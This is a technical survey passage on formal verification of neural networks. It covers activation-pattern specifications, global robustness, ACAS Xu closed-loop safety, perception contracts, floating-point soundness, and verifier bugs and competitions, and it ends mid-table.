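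*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice as "data as specification", in which developers treat the neighbourhoods of labelled examples as their only formal statement of what the network should do. Balls around the MNIST training images covered 0% of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, again found no test image covered at ε = 0.2, the largest radius used in the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

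Larger balls would not solve this. In one example, Geng and colleagues start from a training image of a one and find an image at a distance of 0.2 that the network labels as an eight. The test image most similar to the training image is further away. A ball large enough to reach that test image would also contain the misclassified image, so no sound verifier could certify the ball.

The 0% figure shows that existing certificates give no guarantee for a particular new input. It does not undermine certified accuracy, which estimates how many new images would be classified correctly and receive their own certificates. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen likewise treat verified balls as a way to compare networks, and accept that they guarantee nothing about unchecked balls.

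### Regions defined by activation patterns

Geng and colleagues propose larger regions, defined by which of the network's neurons are active or inactive. A ReLU neuron is active when it outputs a positive number and inactive when it outputs zero. Two images of the digit 1 may have very different pixels and still activate many of the same neurons.

The pattern for a digit is based on how often each neuron is active when the network processes all the training images of that digit. With a threshold δ of 0.99, for example, the pattern requires a neuron to be active if it is active on at least 99% of those images, and inactive if it is active on at most 1%. The pattern ignores all other neurons. An input follows the pattern if it meets all these requirements, however far it is from any training image.

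Lowering δ shrinks the region because more neurons meet the threshold and each adds a condition. The effect on the pattern for the digit one is large.

| δ | Test images of a one that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each required neuron may exclude up to 1% of the training images. These exclusions add up across the pattern's more than 700 required neurons, so the pattern covers only 84% of the test images of the digit one.

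The next step is to prove that the network labels every input in the region as a one. Geng and colleagues use Marabou, a verifier that searches for an input that follows the pattern but gets a higher score for another digit. The pattern fixes the mode of most ReLUs in advance, so Marabou has far fewer combinations to try.

For the digit one at δ = 0.99, Marabou ruled out all nine other digits over the entire input space. With the looser pattern at δ = 1.00, it could rule out only two of the nine, even inside a ball of radius 0.2 around one image. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 1.00 they could construct such an input for every pair of digits.

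The 84% figure is for the digit one, which has the highest coverage. Across all ten digits at δ = 0.99, 78% of test images follow the pattern for their own label.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* raises the coverage by removing conditions that the proof doesn't need. Its most thorough method drops one neuron from the pattern, runs the verifier again, and restores the neuron if the proof fails. For the digit one, this reduced the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised its coverage to 98.6% of test images. The patterns for zero and four reached 98.8% and 97.5%. The paper reports 70% coverage for the original pattern for one, while the first paper reports 84%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The thorough method called the verifier more than 700 times for each digit, with a five-minute limit per call. A faster version that drops several neurons at a time needed about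 30 calls, but its coverage was about five percentage points lower.

The researchers could not verify VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, and could only estimate patterns in its last layers. These patterns covered about 40% of each class's training images. None of the adversarial examples from two standard attacks followed the pattern for the original image's class. However, those attacks aimed only to change the prediction, and an attacker who knew about the patterns could also try to match them.

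### What the patterns leave out

Verifying a pattern proves that the network gives the same answer throughout a region, but the region itself comes from the network. If the network learned to read some sevens as ones, its pattern for one may include those sevens, and the proof will still succeed. The definition doesn't exclude letters or random noise either. The pattern is therefore closer to a definition of what this network treats as a one, though Geng and colleagues call it a candidate for a "machine-checkable definition of digit 1".

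In the paper's own results, 24 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their given label at δ = 0.99. The paper also shows an image labeled seven that follows the pattern for one. It describes that pattern as verified, but its count at δ = 0.99 includes no such image, so the image may belong to the looser pattern at δ = 1.00, which the verifier could not prove.

Geng and colleagues argue that in such cases the dataset's label is often wrong, and that a person would agree with the network. They may be right about many of these images, but someone still has to look at each one to decide, because the proof cannot show whether the network or the label is wrong.

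Patterns also give less protection against attackers than their size suggests. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known successful attacks within 0.05. When they considered only nearby inputs that also followed the pattern at δ = 0.99, they proved all seven robust at 0.05 and six at 0.3. The successful attacks still exist, but they fall outside the pattern, where the proof doesn't apply. To benefit from the proof, a deployed system would have to check every input against the pattern and abstain when it doesn't match. At the coverage above, it would abstain on about a fifth of ordinary digits.

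### Global robustness

A more ambitious goal is a guarantee for every possible input. Requiring local robustness everywhere would be too strict, because any classifier that uses more than one class has inputs right next to a boundary between classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, solve this by letting the classifier abstain, which they write as ⊥. A classifier F is globally robust for a given ε if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε,

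F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

Regions with different answers must therefore be more than ε apart, and the classifier abstains in the gaps between them.

Leino and colleagues build such a classifier by adding an output for abstention to a Lipschitz-bounded network. Let j be the leading class, yᵢ the score of class i, and Kᵢ a bound on how fast that score can change. The score for abstention is

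y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all classes i other than j.

The score for abstention is the strongest rival's score plus the most that the leader's advantage could shrink within distance ε, with the rival rising and the leader falling as fast as the bounds K allow. If the top two scores are 3.2 and 1.8 and every K is 1, the abstention score at ε = 0.5 is 2.8, so the network answers. At ε = 0.8 it is 3.4, so the network abstains. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between two scores directly.

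A network that returns a class only where it is locally robust within ε/2 is globally robust for ε. If it returns a class for each of two inputs no more than ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The midpoint must then have the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class.

Leino and colleagues acknowledge that, in operation, global robustness is the same as certifying each input when it arrives. But developers can establish the global guarantee before deployment, and it covers inputs that no test set contains. They can also train for it. Abstention is never the correct label during training, so the network learns to keep the gaps where it abstains away from the training images.

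The definition of global robustness does not limit how often a network abstains, so a network that always abstains satisfies it. Coverage therefore depends on how many real inputs get an answer. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 ε of 1.58, the network of Leino and colleagues gave a correct and certified answer on 63% of test images. That share may differ in an application, depending on how closely its inputs resemble the test set.

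Global robustness also doesn't make the answers correct. In the earlier example on a line, the true label changes at 0 but the classifier's prediction changes at 0.3. If the classifier abstains within 0.1 of its own boundary, it is globally robust for ε = 0.2. It still answers "negative" at the point 0.1, where the true label is positive.

### Proving it for networks that already exist

Leino and colleagues design the network so that the property holds. Other researchers try to verify the property for networks trained in the ordinary way, using the network's confidence to decide when to abstain. Confidence is the leading class's share after the softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

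An earlier definition required that if the network is confident at x, every input within ε of x must receive the same class. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60%. An operator who rejects answers below 80% confidence would never act on "cat". The new definition therefore forbids a change of class only when the network is confident at both inputs.

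They illustrate the difference with a two-class network whose scores are x and 0. Its confidence reaches 75% at x = 1.10 for one class and at x = −1.10 for the other. Confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart, so the new definition holds for ε = 1.5. The earlier definition fails because −0.4 is within 1.5 of 1.10 and the network assigns it to the other class.

Both definitions are harder to verify than local robustness because neither input is fixed. If x₁ and x₂ can each be anywhere between 0 and 1, bounding them separately allows them to differ by as much as 1, even when ε is 0.1. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by following both inputs through the network together and keeping a bound on the difference between them, which starts at 0.1.

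Their method handles networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs, where the earlier method could handle only 15 in total. One test network recognises human activity from wearable sensors and takes 561 input values. This is progress, but tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, and image classifiers are often far larger than that.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related property: that one of the network's outputs changes by no more than a set amount when the input changes by at most ε. With time limits of seven minutes to two hours per problem, their method and the faster one it builds on together settled 319 of 817 problems (39%). The property may well hold for many of the undecided problems.

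The problems also differ in how much of the input space they cover. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the range of inputs comes from the operating conditions in the original benchmark, and a proof applies to every pair of nearby inputs in that range. The method settled 109 of these 230 problems. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the "global" region is only a box around one image, in which no pixel changes by more than 12/256, or about 0.05. That is far less than the distance of 0.33 between the two closest MNIST test images, so a box around one test image contains no other. A collision-avoidance system takes a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, and engineers can write down the range of each, but nobody has a comparable description of all the photographs an image classifier might receive.

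## Does a verified network make the whole system safe?

Verifying a network does not by itself make the system around it safe. The networks described earlier from the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance prototype are the oldest benchmark for network verifiers, and they passed most of the checks researchers ran. But later work analyzed the networks and the aircraft together over time and found simulated flights in which the networks' advice led to a near-collision. A proof that the whole system is safe has to connect the network's verified property to the rest of the system, including the sensors and the aircraft's motion.

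### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. They must cope with faults and errors, and where appropriate their providers must take measures against specific attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. A robustness certificate could be evidence of protection against adversarial examples, but it could not satisfy the whole article, because it doesn't show that the system is accurate or copes with a broken sensor. The article also doesn't specify a norm or radius, so a developer would have to justify the choice of ε.

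These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard, comes closer to requiring a certificate. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks, with evidence such as certified radii and verifier results. But the standard is voluntary and covers only the network. The developer still has to work out how much robustness the application needs.

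Article 15 does not bind aircraft directly, but the Act requires future EU aviation rules to take its requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the amount of evidence needed will depend on how much authority the AI has and how it affects safety.

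In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. Robustness testing is one item on its list, along with requirements, data quality, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. A certificate could support only the robustness item. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021) already treated verification of the model and verification of the subsystem's requirements as separate steps. EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines yet name the tools or methods for meeting them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

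### A verified property of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu tracks one nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. The advice originally came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes in total, to reproduce the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in altitude (nine values).

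Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues verified is, in words, that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The verifier receives it in this form:

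| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Input: distance | Between 1,500 and 1,800 feet |
| Input: direction of the intruder | Between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4° either side of straight ahead |
| Input: relative heading of the intruder | At least 3.10 radians, or within about 2.4° of the opposite direction |
| Input: own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Input: intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |
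| Output | The score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest |

Katz and colleagues tested the property on 42 networks, and it held for all of them. It covers every combination of values in these ranges, not just a ball around one input.

Even so, satisfying the property does not help prevent a collision. The aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Two aircraft at the same altitude have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other, so every same-altitude encounter that meets the input condition ends in one, whatever the network advises. Safety depends on advice given much earlier, while the property only tests whether the advice is sensible once the aircraft are this close.

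Local robustness is even further from collision avoidance, since it shows only that slightly different readings would produce the same advice. Katz and colleagues tested it at five inputs to one network. At one of these, the advice stayed the same up to a distance somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05.

A failed check does not always indicate a hazard either. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

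### Following the aircraft over time

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position becomes the network's next input. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each piece of advice immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Every flight starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, and the network runs once a second.

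The analysis works backwards from the collision.

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advice that the aircraft was following.
3. Round these earlier states to points on a grid, run the networks on each point, and keep only the points where they give that advice.
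4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which shows that the cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which gives a complete flight from a permitted start to a near-collision.

Rounding the inputs leaves a finite number to try, so the method only has to run the networks, not analyze their layers. But any proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs. When the search found a dangerous flight, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

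The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one flight, the intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path. The system advised a turn that took the aircraft back into that path. In another, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was flying slowly and the two still came too close.

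Many of the dangerous flights combined a slow aircraft with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the aircraft's own speed. They proved that the system is safe when it rounds its inputs and the aircraft flies between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They also tested speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second using the original networks, and again found a near-collision, at 964.1 feet per second.

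These flights are consistent with the earlier proofs. Katz and colleagues had proved the head-on property for all the inputs it covers, so the networks satisfied it at every second of every flight. The danger came from the sequence of advice. A turn may start too late, or later advice may undo an earlier turn. A condition on a single run of a network cannot describe how the aircraft responds or what the network will advise next.

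Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. In those near-collisions, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 feet per second that the backward search found.

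These encounters are rare, so the system could still prevent many more collisions than it causes. Earlier evaluations measured this by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. However, in the flight with the intruder behind, the system caused a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened. The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not describe later versions of ACAS Xu.

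### The embedding gap

In another near-collision, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end. At that moment the intruder's direction passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −π to π. This angle is one of the network's inputs, so the input changed by its full range even though the aircraft had barely moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Certifying a small ball around the input before the jump would not have revealed the problem, because the input after the jump lies outside that ball.

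Conversely, some network inputs correspond to no physical situation. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of a yes-or-no question encoded as 0 or 1. Verifiers usually allow every value in between, because checking 0 and 1 as separate cases is much slower. A verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, which is not a possible answer.

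*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network's numbers to proofs about the system. A function e converts physical quantities into inputs for the network f, and a function u converts the network's outputs back into physical quantities. The rest of the system uses u∘f∘e, which applies e, then f, then u. A proof that the system is safe needs three lemmas.

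1. If a component meets a requirement Φ, stated in physical units, then any system that uses it in the given way is safe.
2. If a network has a property Ξ, stated in the network's own numbers, then u∘f∘e meets Φ.
3. The trained network f has property Ξ.

A network verifier proves only the third lemma.

Daggitt and colleagues work through an example of a car that must never leave a straight road, which extends 3 units to either side of its centre line. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. The controller, a small neural network, receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in sideways velocity.

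For the first lemma, let p₀ and p₁ be the previous and current positions and p₂ the next one. Velocity and wind together moved the car by p₁ − p₀ in the last step. In the next step they move it by the same amount, plus the controller's change c and the change in wind w:

p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c + w = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w.

The sensor readings are r₀ = p₀ + d₀ and r₁ = p₁ + d₁, where d₀ and d₁ are the errors. The requirement Φ is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

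|c + 2r₁ − r₀| < 1.25.

In other words, c must equal r₀ − 2r₁ plus some remainder k smaller than 1.25 in size. Substituting this into the equation for p₂ cancels the positions and leaves

p₂ = d₀ − 2d₁ + k + w.

The sensor errors contribute at most 0.25 + 0.5, the wind at most 1, and k less than 1.25. These add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then within 3.25, and the same argument covers the following step. The requirement's limit of 1.25 is the 3 allowed by the road's width minus the maximum contributions of the sensor errors and the wind.

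The second lemma concerns units. The software converts each reading r to (r + 4)/8 before it reaches the network, so the limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₁ and x₀ are the converted current and previous readings and y is the network's output, the requirement becomes

2.75 < y + 16x₁ − 8x₀ < 5.25.

For the third lemma, a verifier searches for permitted inputs that break either of these limits and finds none. If the deployed software divided by 6 instead of 8, the proof about the network would remain valid, but the car could leave the road. Daggitt and colleagues' tool, also called Vehicle, generates the converted conditions automatically to prevent such mismatches.

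Robustness would be the wrong property to certify for this car. A controller that always returns 0 is perfectly stable, but if the wind rises to 1 and stays there, the car drifts one unit per step and is off the road by the fourth. The proof requires the output to change with the readings in a particular way.

Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy example, because a real controller would also have to follow a route and avoid obstacles. The proof also assumes that the sensor error never exceeds 0.25. If the position comes from a camera and a second neural network, someone has to establish that limit too.

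### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how far an estimate may be from the true state while the rest of the system remains safe. In the car example, the contract requires the reading to be within 0.25 of the true position. Engineers can prove that the system is safe under the contract without analysing the camera, and separately check whether the perception network meets the contract.

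A robustness certificate covers only part of that check. It can bound how much the estimate changes when the image changes slightly, but the contract limits how far the estimate can be from the truth. A certificate that the estimate moves by at most 0.05 is enough to prove the contract if the estimate for the original image is off by 0.2, but not if that original error is unknown.

Proving a contract for every image is harder, because it requires a description of the images that each physical state can produce. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) lists several approaches to this for runway landing and lane tracking, including contracts, simplified networks and mathematical models of how the camera forms an image. Luo and Liu note that few studies handle camera images directly. Bak and Tran's rounding does not help, because it relies on a state made up of a few numbers.

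### Checking all the outputs together

Luo and Liu studied a network that locates 23 points on a parked aeroplane in a photograph. Other software uses these points to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. The application needs both to be accurate, so it matters how the errors in the 23 points combine.

Suppose there are only two points, with horizontal errors a and b. The calculated orientation depends on a − b, which must stay between −2 and 2, and the calculated position depends on a + b, which must stay between −10 and 10. If both errors are 3, the result is acceptable, because a − b is 0 and a + b is 6. A verifier that checks each point separately needs a limit on each error that is safe for every value the other error is allowed to take. If it uses the same limit for both, that limit can be at most 1, because errors of 1 and −1 already differ by 2.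 It would therefore reject the acceptable shift of 3.

Earlier work checked each point separately in this way. Luo and Liu instead give the verifier one joint condition on all 23 points. They calculate a set that contains every output the network could produce for the permitted images, then search it for a combination of errors that breaks the joint condition. If there is none, the network is robust for those images. Otherwise the result is unknown, because the set may also contain outputs the network can't produce.

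They started from 200 photographs and pasted in one to four objects found at airports, such as people and vehicles. Each test covered the original photograph, the altered versions and all blends of them. The table gives the results for one added object that does not overlap the aeroplane. For comparison, they also ran the network on 100 random blends per photograph and counted the photographs whose blends all passed.

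| Allowed error in orientation (per axis) | Allowed error in position (three axes) | Passed random tests | Verified jointly | Verified separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5° | 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2° | 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

From the separate checks alone, it would seem that nothing can be guaranteed at 5°, but the joint check succeeds for 196 of 198 photographs with the same network. The separate checks failed because they required more than the application needs.

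The percentages leave out photographs for which the network's errors were already too large before any object was added. At 1° this excluded 103 of the 200 photographs, and the joint check succeeded for ten of the remaining 97, or 5% of the original set. Objects that overlap the aeroplane are harder to verify. With four of them and the loosest limits, every photograph passed the random tests, but the joint check verified only 51.6%.

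The guarantee is narrower than "robust to people and vehicles" suggests. A blend of two photographs shows a half-transparent vehicle rather than one that has moved, so the permitted images do not cover a vehicle driving past. Luo and Liu also use a linear approximation to convert the limits on orientation and position into limits on the points, so the proof establishes the limits on the points but only approximately establishes the limits on orientation and position that the application needs.

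### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

When engineers can't prove a limit on perception errors, they can measure how often each error occurs. A confusion matrix records, for each true state, how often the network reports each possible state. A model of the system can then sample the network's output at these frequencies, apply the controller's action, and update the system's state. From this model, a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state.

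Suppose an aeroplane on a taxiway can be left of the centre line, on it, or right of it. The controller steers right if the network outputs "left", steers left if it outputs "right", and otherwise goes straight. When the aeroplane is on the left, steering right returns it to the centre, going straight keeps it on the left, and steering left takes it off the taxiway. Three networks, all 95% accurate, produce very different risks.

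| Reports "left" | Reports "centre" | Reports "right" | Chance of leaving the taxiway before returning to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 4% | 1% | About 1% |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the aeroplane returns to the centre with probability 0.95 at each step and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.01, so the chance that it leaves before returning is 0.01/0.96. Accuracy alone, certified or not, cannot distinguish these networks because it counts all errors equally.

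In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) used this kind of model for an experimental system that guides aeroplanes along taxiways by camera. They added a shield, a program that blocks risky actions while the system runs. For each action in each state, they calculated the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps if all later choices are the safest possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a limit λ.

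With perfect perception, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided that the system starts safe and the shield never blocks every action. Small risks add up, so with λ = 0.001 the bound is about 9.5% after 100 steps.

When perception is imperfect, the network outputs a set of possible states, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are acceptable for every state in the set. This does not give an overall guarantee, so Scarbro and colleagues estimate the overall risk with a model built from confusion matrices. They found that their shield can make unsafe states less likely than a shield designed for perfect perception does.

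Such a calculation is only as accurate as the frequencies in the matrix, which come from a particular set of images and may be wrong in different weather or under attack. In the simple taxiway model, each error is independent of the last, but successive camera images look alike, so a network that misreads one may misread the next ten.

### Does robust perception make systems safer?

Mangal and colleagues argue that a verified network can make the whole system safe, based on two observations from earlier studies of camera-guided systems. Calinescu and colleagues (2022) and Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) found that more accurate perception can lead to stronger formal guarantees for the whole system. Calinescu and colleagues also found that networks trained to be robust tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are locally robust.

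The second observation suggests a practical use for certificates. Suppose a network is 95% accurate overall and 80% of its inputs pass a robustness check. It might be 99% accurate on those inputs and 79% on the rest. Engineers could measure a separate confusion matrix for each group and have the aeroplane slow down or stop whenever the check fails. The system model would include this behaviour, and the system's calculated risk could fall even though the network had not changed.

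The evidence is indirect. It combines a link between robustness and accuracy with a link between accuracy and system safety, and neither shows that a larger certified radius makes a system safer. In the taxiway example, robust training would increase the risk if it replaced reports of "centre" with "right", even at the same accuracy. The correlation may also fail under attack, since the images that Ghiasi and colleagues altered received certificates despite their wrong labels.

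## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

A proof about a whole system relies on a proved property of its network, and most proofs of such properties assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, so it may not have the property. The certifier is also a program, and it can round its own results the wrong way or contain a bug. Researchers have found false certificates from all three causes.

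### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Double precision keeps 53, so between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can store only even numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the effect with three terms, rounding downwards:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

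In the first calculation, the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so it rounds the sum to 2⁵³ and the 1 disappears. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. The result also depends on the precision used. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, and 1 in double precision.

A neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, the order can also change from one run to the next.

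### Rounding inside the certifier

For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If a program rounds this distance up, its certified radius includes a few inputs beyond the boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such inputs in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, using unmodified models. When they used ordinary rounded arithmetic to measure the size of the attacker's change, they found violations for more than 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of MNIST digits, and up to 15% for a neural network certified by a verifier. When they required the true size of the change to be within the certified radius, the rates fell but stayed above zero.

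Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably solve this, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues exploited errors ranging from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some of their attacks still worked after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius.

Their remedy is to round outwards. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound on every intermediate result, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and certifies only the lower bound on the radius. With three decimal digits, for example, a radius of 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and the program certifies 0.333. This takes at least twice as much arithmetic, but it makes the computed radius safe for the exact network.

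### Bugs in a reference implementation

Outward rounding does not help if the program evaluates the wrong formula. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code Leino and colleagues published for their globally robust networks. One bug made the code compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small for some networks with small weights. To demonstrate the bug, they trained an ordinary MNIST network and altered its weights in a way that barely affected its true Lipschitz constants. The code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, compared with 63% for the network Leino and colleagues had trained for robustness. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images.

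A second bug made the code certify any input for which the network gave all classes the same score, whatever the radius. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for such inputs.

The design also had a flaw. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration, a common way to estimate it, approaches the true value from below. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true constant is 2. Starting from the direction (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58 and then 1.96. If the program stops there, the estimate is 2% too low and the certified radius is about 2% too large.

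Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. It uses Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which here is √5 ≈ 2.24, is never less than the constant. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives a product whose constant is the square of the original one. The same calculation on the product, followed by a square root, therefore gives a closer bound of 2.03, and another round gives 2.001.

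The verified program avoids rounding by storing every number as an exact fraction, which is slow. Computing the constants for a CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours, but it only has to be done once per network. Proving code correct also takes roughly ten times as much work as writing it, according to Tobler and colleagues. That much work is practical for a short Lipschitz check but much harder to manage for a general verifier.

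### How the yearly competition checks verifiers

Developers of general verifiers rely mainly on testing their tools against each other. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run such tests every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

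The organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, usually don't know whether a network meets its specification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation. It must supply an input that breaks the specification, and the organisers run the network on that input to check.

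Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the permitted range. If a specification covered inputs from 0 to 1 and the only violation was at 1.00005, one tool could correctly prove the property while another earned points for "violating" it. Since 2026, the input has had to be exactly within the permitted range. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic.

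These rules catch a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a set of problems on vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

### Problems with known answers

To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points while resisting attacks elsewhere in the ball, which produced 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Any verifier that reports a proof for a ball containing one of these counterexamples must be wrong.

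Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on the same two networks. In one of their search modes, both reported proofs for all ten balls that contained hidden counterexamples. Both tools used a library that treated neighbouring windows as never overlapping, so it mishandled layers that average over small windows of an image. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, since both had it. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's 2023 version also gave false proofs, and its developers could not establish why.

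*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, by Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), took the opposite approach and built 225 problems whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument. Several of the five tested verifiers wrongly reported some of these problems as non-robust, for example when ε was 99.9% of the exact distance at which the prediction changes. Numerical tolerances caused most of these errors. Such false alarms make a verifier less useful but don't create false confidence. A separate set of non-robust problems exposed a more dangerous bug that made a popular verifier produce false proofs until its developers corrected it.

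The 2026 competition included an updated SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, a set of 100 problems built from logical formulas with known answers. The table shows results for six tools that entered both.

| Tool | SAT ReLU (100 problems): solved | Wrong | SoundnessBench (60 problems): solved | Wrong |
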